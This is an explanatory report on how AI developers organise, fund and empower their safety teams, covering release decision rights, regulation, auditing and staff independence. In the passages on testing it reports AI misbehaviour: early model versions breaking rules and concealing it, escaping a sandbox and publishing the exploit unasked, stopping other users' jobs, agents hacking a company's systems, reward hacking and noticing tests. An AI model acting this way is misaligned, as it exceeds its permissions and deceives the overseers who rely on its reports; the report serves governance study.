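# How companies organise, fund and judge their AI safety teams

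## What corporate AI safety teams do

A corporate AI safety team is a group inside a company whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's AI systems. The best-known teams are at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The staff study why models misbehave, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, build filters meant to prevent such help, and report their findings to the executives who decide on a release. The parent company is the one that employs, funds and appraises the team, either the developer itself or the group that owns it (Alphabet, in the case of Google DeepMind).

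Corporate safety teams have a conflict of interest because the company that profits from releasing a model also employs the people who may find reasons not to release it. OpenAI faced this conflict in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after tests in early August, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that parts of the model's development and release were delayed by several weeks while staff strengthened its protections. The model went on sale on September 3. A safety finding can therefore delay a flagship product, at least for a while. But *Path to Astra* gives no original launch date, so outsiders have only the company's word for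 how long the delay was.

The word "alignment" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In AI research, it means getting a model to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. In management, "strategic alignment" means how far a unit's goals and output serve the parent company's business strategy. A team can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, researchers who show, a month before launch, that a new model deceives its users have done excellent work on AI alignment, but their finding may conflict with the company's sales goals.

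### Four kinds of unit

Organisation charts differ a lot between companies, but most of the daily work is safety research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards or risk governance.

Safety researchers study why a model behaves as it does and how training could improve its behaviour. Some work on interpretability, which means trying to work out what the numerical activity inside the network represents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from general sale because of its hacking ability, describes a few rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the fact. Interpretability staff found that internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at those moments, even where the model's written reasoning left its intent unclear.

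Alignment researchers work more directly on how models behave. After AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to do something similar. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can notice that they are being tested. All this research produces papers, testing methods and changes to the training of the next model.

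Dangerous-capability testers measure what a model could do if misused. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so the testers either use a version without the refusal training or correct the score afterwards. On one of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra, the correction raised the score from 63.33% to 90%, past the alarm threshold of 80%. The test has 60 questions on the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory work, and the threshold is the consensus score of human experts. Astra had refused a large share of the questions, and OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers. On another test, of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, Astra scored 55.78% against a threshold of 31%, with no correction needed. Astra's final scores were above the thresholds on three of four such tests, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat the model as highly capable in biology.

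Safeguards teams work on the version of a model that customers use. OpenAI's layers of safeguards include refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen for misuse, and later detection of abuse. This is the safety work most closely tied to sales. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant blocks lifted. The safeguards made the general release possible, so the people who built them helped to sell the model as well as restrict it.

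They also have a commercial reason to block less, since mistaken blocks annoy paying customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than its predecessor, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. The drop could come from fewer false alarms or from a weaker filter, so it needs to be checked with separate tests of what gets through.

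Risk governance means turning findings into a judgement the company can act on. It starts from a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Testers compile a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, uses to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with protections, and estimates the remaining risk. The committee then makes a recommendation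 to OpenAI's leadership, which takes the final decision.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

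Some of these documents now also have a legal purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Where safety teams end

Responsible-AI or ethics teams usually deal with fairness, bias and privacy. Content moderators decide what users may generate or share and act against accounts that break the rules. Security staff protect the company's computers and the files that contain the trained model. All three groups reduce harm, so a company can truthfully count them when it talks about safety in general, but the teams that work on safety frameworks focus mostly on larger disasters.

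Companies' safety frameworks differ in how large a harm must be to qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it found that persuasion, such as political manipulation by chatbot, did not fit its criteria, and moved the subject to its rules on model behaviour and product use. Anthropic's framework for regulatory compliance has a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage.

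In practice, the areas of safety work overlap. The Astra system card reports tests on eating disorders and self-harm among teenagers alongside tests on the design of pathogens. Anthropic put its checks on child safety and political bias for Mythos Preview in an appendix, on the grounds that they mattered less for a model with so few users. Security is the hardest area to separate from the rest. Whoever steals a model can run it without the company's filters, so the Preparedness Framework requires security controls as well as safeguards against misuse. A model that can hack is also a possible intruder itself. OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning of Astra agents and trigger a security response when they detect high-risk activity, so the same incident is both an alignment and a security problem.

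### One model from training to release

Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow, because Anthropic described its own mistakes along the way in some detail.

While Anthropic was training one of its models, safety researchers watched for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, and regularly ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour. They saw some reward hacking and could not tell how it would carry over to real use. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because this model showed such a large jump in ability, the company kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group during that time.

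A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic staff, looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on February 24, 2026, after research leadership reviewed the recommendation.

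Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including other users' jobs.

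Anthropic's retrospective gives plausible reasons why the 24-hour check missed this. The automated auditor was bad at simulating very long working sessions, rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use. The company adjusted the training several times in response and reported that the final model was much improved. It plans to repeat the check for future models, but a good part of this model's testing happened while Anthropic's own staff were using it on the company's servers.

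Anthropic's capability testers tested the model for the dangers listed in the company's safety framework. In one biology trial, participants used the model to help plan a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It could not be confident that the model also fell short of the lower threshold, for known weapons, so safeguards staff applied real-time classifiers and controlled who could be exempt from them. In cybersecurity, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

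Under Anthropic's procedure, subject experts write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the company's existing risk assessment. This process produces a system card, which describes one model and the tests on it, and a Risk Report, which covers the overall danger from all the company's models and its protections. The Mythos Preview system card appeared on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic's most consequential safety decision about the model was to give it only to selected partners, for defensive security work, and the company noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

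By the autumn, OpenAI's sequence for Astra looked similar, with alignment tests that could block internal use and a period of restricted access before wider use by staff. This practice seems recent, because in a survey published in July, OpenAI said that outside testers finished their safety tests after broad internal deployment.

### How companies divide the work

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five companies answered the accompanying survey, in which the institute asked them to list their technical safety research teams and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. It also asked how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice.

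| Company | Safety teams it listed | Its own description of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams or projects, among them Preparedness, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations | Published, implementation in progress |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Published, substantially implemented |
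| Meta | One team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment; one for AI security | Published, substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | None published |
| Google DeepMind | No list | Published, fully implemented |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to assign its team to a category, product safety, which includes jailbreak prevention and classifiers. It was also the only one to give a headcount, of ten or more. Z.ai's Safety Center would roughly correspond to Anthropic's safeguards team. Meta puts its testers and alignment researchers in one team, and lists AI security, which many companies would treat as a separate field, as another safety team. OpenAI's answer mixes subteams with projects, so it is unclear how many teams it has. No company listed risk committees, but the question asked only about technical research.

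Less information is available about the companies that did not respond. The Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with two layers, a team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI did not answer the survey, so that finding rests on what the company had made public. The available lists of teams are the companies' own descriptions. They are good evidence of what each company regards as safety work, but they date quickly because companies close and merge such teams. Counting teams would be a poor way to compare companies, because "safety team" can mean a group that studies deception in future models or one that keeps a current chatbot from answering questions it shouldn't.

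## Who can delay or stop a model

A more useful comparison starts from a disagreement. Suppose a company's testers conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive thinks they are wrong. What happens next depends on decision rights, meaning the formal power to advise on, delay, block or approve the training, internal use or release of a model. From weakest to strongest, a safety team or officer might have any of these:

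- Being consulted: the decision-maker hears the team's view but does not have to respond to it.
- Advising: the team makes a formal recommendation, as a fixed step in the procedure.
- Escalating to the board: the team can take its objection past the chief executive to the directors.
- Delaying: the team can hold a model back for a while, for example by demanding more tests, but cannot refuse for good.
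- Vetoing subject to override: the team's refusal stands unless someone more senior reverses it.
- Vetoing without override: nobody else in the company can reverse the refusal.

The order is only rough, because a team whose written advice always reaches the directors may have more influence than one that can insist on two more weeks of testing.

### Where each company stands

The main developers set out who can delay or stop a model in their safety frameworks, and several rewrote them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in force since July 8. OpenAI's rules on who decides are still in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to them there. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. In the same month, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*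 (2026) introduced the second version of the company's rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | Main safety body or officer | Place on the scale | Who takes the final decision | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advising | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Joint approval, in effect a veto of uncertain strength | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | No set procedure; in one special case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve first |
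| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Probably a veto, with unclear override | "Appropriate governance function" for some limited releases; otherwise "we" | Not stated in the rules on accepting risk |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Delaying, subject to override | Chief AI Officer | No set procedure; the board has general oversight |

xAI is harder to place. Its framework of August 2025 planned to give each major danger, such as cyberattacks, a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it. That is a duty, and someone can have a duty to reduce a risk without any power to stop a release.

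Many developers have published no framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that have one. They are the five above plus Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. No Chinese developer, including Z.ai, is on the list, which predates the 2026 revisions.

### When the chief executive disagrees

At OpenAI the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, at least at first. If the group's members cannot agree on their advice, the chair decides what it will be. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends against release, the chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision under OpenAI's rules, and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can even decide without the group's participation, under a clause added to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster".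 The clause has a reasonable purpose, since the group could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review, but it also means that the chief executive does not have to wait for the group's advice.

The group makes a few decisions itself. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. These decisions matter because no one has to make a recommendation about a model that falls outside the framework.

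No clause requires OpenAI's chief executive to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee about overruling the group, though the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. When OpenAI launches a major model, it must publish its reasons for the decision, but it does not have to publish what the group recommended.

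The board can reverse the decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee itself could halt a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. On paper, this power is close to the top of the scale, but it belongs to directors, who would need to learn of the dispute in time to act.

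At Anthropic, a safety officer shares the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft Risk Report and colleagues' criticism of it, then make the "ultimate determination". The officer's listed duties include approving decisions on development and deployment. This seems to mean that a model does not go ahead if the officer sides with the testers, because it lacks one of the two approvals.

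I would not lean too hard on that reading, though.

The policy has no rule for breaking a tie. It also describes the officer only as a "designated member of staff" and does not specify who appoints or removes that person, so the strength of the veto depends on whether the officer could use it without losing the job.

If the officer sides with the chief executive, the testers are overruled, but Anthropic must pass their objections further than OpenAI would have to. The two executives must promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. The Trust can then request an outside review. Anthropic (2026) gave it that power in April, along with the right to approve the choice of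 reviewers. The policy has no procedure for the board or the Trust to reverse an ordinary decision, though the board presumably could, because it has authority over the chief executive.

The one exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that even if AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, the company can go ahead because its own model adds little to the danger from its rivals' models. If that argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. In this case the Trust has a veto, and the policy provides no way to override it.

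GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre for AI governance, describes the trigger more loosely, as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk. The difference could matter a lot, because most arguments for releasing a model will include some comparison with competitors, and someone has to judge whether it was a major reason or a minor one. The policy does not specify who. The first judgement presumably falls to the chief executive and the officer, who would lose sole control of the decision if they answered "major".

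Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to apply to the imagined dispute. They define critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches one can go ahead if "we assess" that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, an "appropriate governance function" can accept the risk without the usual capability assessment. The February 2025 version was more specific about who might decide. It named three internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold.

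A council whose approval is required can also refuse, which would put it near the top of the scale. But the rules on accepting risk do not settle whether the head of Google DeepMind, or of Google, could overrule the council. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary on the framework's latest version, calls the update an improvement overall but its new governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

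At Meta, a dispute over a model might never reach the chief executive, who has no role in the governance section of the company's framework. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk together assign the model a risk threshold, based on tests of the version without safeguards. The threshold determines which security measures the model needs. It is unclear what happens if the two disagree. One passage in the framework lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. A later passage says that deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval and that the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. Together, the passages seem to let the Director slow a model down until the Chief AI Officer objects. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general, but it is unlikely to overrule a decision supported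 by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Individual employees can raise concerns through the channels for reporting misconduct. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, updates the board on them every quarter, and notifies it promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. At Meta, all reports eventually reach the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, and the framework has no exception for reports about one of them.

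But Anthropic's channel is for breaches of the policy. A tester who believes the chief executive followed every step and still made a terrible decision may have no breach to report. Meta's protocol, which was still in development when the framework came out, would also cover specific and substantial dangers to the public, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

### Training and internal use

Someone may want to stop a model before its release. A right to stop it that began only at release would have come too late for the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview.

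Google DeepMind's framework has the clearest gap here. For misuse risks, the company requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release, not for internal use or further development. For models that could speed up AI research itself, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but still not for further development. Protections against theft of the model apply throughout. Exempting internal use from the misuse rule makes some sense, because a would-be terrorist cannot misuse a model that only staff can reach. But it gives a tester worried about misuse little basis in the framework for seeking a delay before release.

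OpenAI's rules begin earlier. A model with "High" hacking ability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This rule should bind everyone, including the chief executive, but leadership also has the final say on whether a model is Critical. When OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra in the summer of 2026, it attributed the pauses to "we", so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board ordered them.

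At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer decide on development as well as deployment, but reports to the board and the Trust are less frequent than these decisions. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model. If it starts using a model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

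Meta has a rule for trials of a new model on a small share of its users before a general launch. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than models it tried before, Meta makes a preliminary assessment. If the assessment shows a materially higher risk, the company must add safeguards before the trial can proceed.

### What the law requires

European and American law mostly regulates the procedure and lets companies choose who decides. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

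Three measures in that chapter concern the position of safety staff. Under Measure 8.1, companies should define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate, for example through internal audit. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies should make sure that these people have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, which covers culture and incentives, staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk should have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge it without bias. Under the AI Act as passed, the European Commission could enforce the duties behind the code from August 2026.

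This sets a minimum requirement, but it would do little to settle the imagined dispute, because a company could satisfy Measure 8.1 by writing down that the safety team advises and the chief executive decides. Meta did not sign, but it has a clause much like Measure 8.2, requiring the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work.

European law has also given a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary of OpenAI. OpenAI says the subsidiary is the provider of its most capable models in the EU, and that the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The directors could in principle object to a European launch that the chief executive wanted, but the framework gives them no express power to block it. Material changes to the framework also go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight",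 which is weaker than requiring their approval.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Developers must also give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This reporting duty comes close to giving staff a legal right to escalate concerns, and it covers serious dangers as well as breaches of the law.

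California law holds companies to their own frameworks, so it matters which document sets out who decides. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for California, but for the details of deployment governance that document only refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers legal requirements that differ from it in separate documents. Both companies therefore keep their most detailed rules on who decides outside the document written for the regulator. It is unclear whether California could penalise a company whose chief executive ignored those rules.

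New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the testers in the imagined case a legal argument as well as a technical one. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's approach, which has developers publish a framework and report incidents.

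### Why a right may go unused

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. No model release was at issue. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Altman returned to a largely new board. Dismissing him was the strongest power the old directors had, and they had full legal authority to use it, but they could not make the decision last. A committee that wanted to halt a flagship model today would have to consider how staff, investors and customers would react, as well as what its charter allows.

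Timing also makes it harder to stop a model. Anthropic's board and Trust normally hear of a decision after the executives have made it. In a full external review, the company asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. It hopes to move the external review ahead of the board's review, but has not committed to that. Asking a company to withdraw a product that people already use is much harder than asking it to delay a launch.

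The evidence is also rarely clear enough to make a refusal comfortable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. If an officer blocks a model over a disputed test result, everyone in the company can see the losses, but nobody can show that the decision prevented a disaster. OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible if a better filter would solve the problem, but it also makes the group more likely to propose conditions for a launch than to oppose one.

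Companies can also point to their rivals to justify a release. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. A tester may correctly warn that a model is dangerous and still be overruled on the grounds that customers can get something similar elsewhere.

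A group that has rights under a company's safety policy may not control that policy. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. It also decides on changes to the framework after hearing the group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The Trust is only consulted, even on changes to the clause that gives it a veto. Its power to elect directors gives it some protection, but that works slowly.

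An unused veto can still be useful. A chief executive who expects a refusal may fix the problem beforehand, so that the launch looks smooth on record. Formal rights are also not always necessary, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell whether a safety officer who never refuses has had no reason to or is afraid to. It would help to know how often leaders overrule their safety advisers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to publishing that number.

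## Independence from the people being checked

Whether a safety officer dares to refuse a launch depends partly on what the people who want the launch can do to the officer afterwards. Independence is the degree to which those who build and sell a model cannot control the appointment, pay, budget, information or findings of those who check it. A company can grant or withhold each part separately:

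- Reporting line: whom the checkers answer to, for example a product manager, the chief executive or the board.
- Appointment and removal: who chooses the checkers, who can dismiss them, and on what grounds.
- Budget: whose money pays for their staff, tests and computing power.
- Pay and appraisal: who decides on their raises, bonuses and promotions.
- Access to information: whether they can look for themselves or see only what the builders show them.
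- Freedom to report: whether they need permission to tell the board, a regulator or the public what they found.

NASA's safety staff had good formal standing in the agency but little money of their own. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, an inquiry called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, and NASA set one up at headquarters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, the head of the new office never got that authority, and safety work around the agency still depended on other programmes for funding. Government auditors had warned in 1990 that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were meant to oversee.

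The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money if a launch is delayed. But they learn about a model mainly from what the executives send them, unless they request an outside review.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) mentions a stress-testing team at Anthropic whose explicit job is to show how the company's own alignment strategies could fail. Anthropic pays the team's members, but it published their review of its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so they had some freedom to report their findings.

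### Builders, challengers and auditors

Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model to keep checks independent. It divides risk work between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and internal auditors who check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the model would work in an AI company.

The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product, and who are responsible for finding and reducing its risks. In an AI company, this responsibility would run from a project's lead researcher up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The second line consists of specialists who help the builders manage risk and challenge them when they do it badly. Schuett would put a risk management team there, under a chief risk officer, along with lawyers and compliance staff who advise but do not decide. The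 third line, internal audit, is the only one outside management. It examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

Suppose a company is building a filter to block questions about biological weapons. The builders would train and test it. The risk specialists would help decide what counts as an adequate test and object if the evidence was weak. The auditors would later check whether the builders had run the test as agreed and whether anyone had listened to the objections.

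It is less obvious where existing safety teams belong. Schuett's sample organisation chart places alignment researchers with the other research teams, as builders. He suggests that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. On this view, much of what companies list as safety work counts as building. Engineers on a safeguards team may care a great deal about safety, but they are badly placed to certify a filter they designed, and under the model a different team should report on how well it works.

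In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett looked at AI developers in 2023 and found no public sign that any of them had adopted the model, although the big technology companies had internal audit teams.

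The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured only managers' perceptions of risk.

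Critics of the model argue that several layers of control can give a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another has dealt with the problem. Risk specialists may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett replies that the results depend mostly on how a company implements the model. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

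### What internal audit would add

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific unit, not just any audit that a company does itself. The unit evaluates risk management, is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely heavily on what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's methods.

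Schuett argues that auditors in an AI company could ask which dangerous capabilities the testers had left out, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff treated the safety framework as more than a formality, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor with access to the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, could tell the board how often the chief executive had overruled the group.

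*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a company would have to make.

| Question | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model and its tests; surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as release decisions | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer but can miss technical failures. |
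| Who does it | Employees; an employed head of audit with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less and needs sensitive material. |
| How often | Yearly; two or four times a year; after an unexpected event; continuously, through automated checks | Frequent audits stay up to date but take more time from the staff under review. |
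| What auditors can see | Policies and organisation charts; written procedures; interviews and incident records; technical material, such as logs and model weights | More access gives stronger evidence but raises the risk of a leak. |

An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether the rules are sensible, but not whether anyone follows them. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, but it still failed to patch known vulnerabilities. An audit of its governance documents alone could have missed that failure.

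Gomez and colleagues consider an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists the most flexible option. The most sensitive material could then stay with the head of audit or a few employees. Companies can also give outsiders limited access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two models and capped how much it could query.

The biggest practical difficulty is speed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so about three could appear between yearly audits. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks. Astra went on sale about a month after its alarming hacking tests, so a rapid review started then would probably have finished after the launch. Internal audit is therefore better for fixing the procedure for the next model than for settling a dispute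 about the current one, unless the company is willing to delay the release.

A formal line to the board also does not guarantee that auditors will be independent in practice. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. A company could recruit auditors from its own safety teams, but some would then be checking controls they had recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a former safety researcher audits such work, which is sensible but would leave even fewer candidates.

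### Protecting the safety staff themselves

Internal audit would not change the safety staff's position in the company. Auditors could criticise the work of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership would still appoint the group's members. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes changing the position of safety staff, with independent US government agencies as the model.

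Caputo's main example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law protects them from dismissal without cause. The bank pays its costs from interest on the securities it holds, so it does not have to ask Congress for money. A president who wanted a booming economy before an election could not easily replace the governors or cut their budget.

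Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and to the advisory group that reviews its findings. The company would need a reason to remove their members. The board would ratify appointments, on which it previously had only a right to be consulted. A separate fund that does not depend on the company's continued growth would pay for both groups.

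Caputo's reason is that the board is supposed to restrain OpenAI's chief executive but relies for its information on groups whose members the chief executive can choose. He was describing the rules as of October 2024. OpenAI has since rewritten them without adopting that part of the proposal.

The plan has drawbacks, some of which Caputo acknowledges. Protected safety staff could slow decisions and use money that would otherwise go towards useful products. US courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reason, that they obstruct an executive who must be able to act. Protection from removal would also cover staff with poor judgement. A company would want to replace a safety officer who repeatedly blocked harmless models, but might struggle to show that this caution was misconduct.

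The strength of a protection also depends on who can take it away. Agencies get their protection from laws that a president cannot repeal alone. A company's board could adopt a policy protecting safety staff one year and delete it the next. The same protection would be harder to remove if it were written into employment contracts or the company's charter.

The separate fund has a similar weakness. It would protect the team's budget, but many employees of AI companies also own shares or options. A tester paid from the fund could still lose a lot of money if a delayed launch lowered the company's value.

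### Does separation lead to better decisions?

The proposals share an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People who build a model gain from understating its risks.
2. People who control someone's career can bend that person's judgement.
3. Separating the checkers from the builders weakens that control.
4. Therefore, separation leads to better decisions.

The conclusion also depends on separated checkers still knowing enough about the model, and having enough influence, for their less biased judgement to make a difference.

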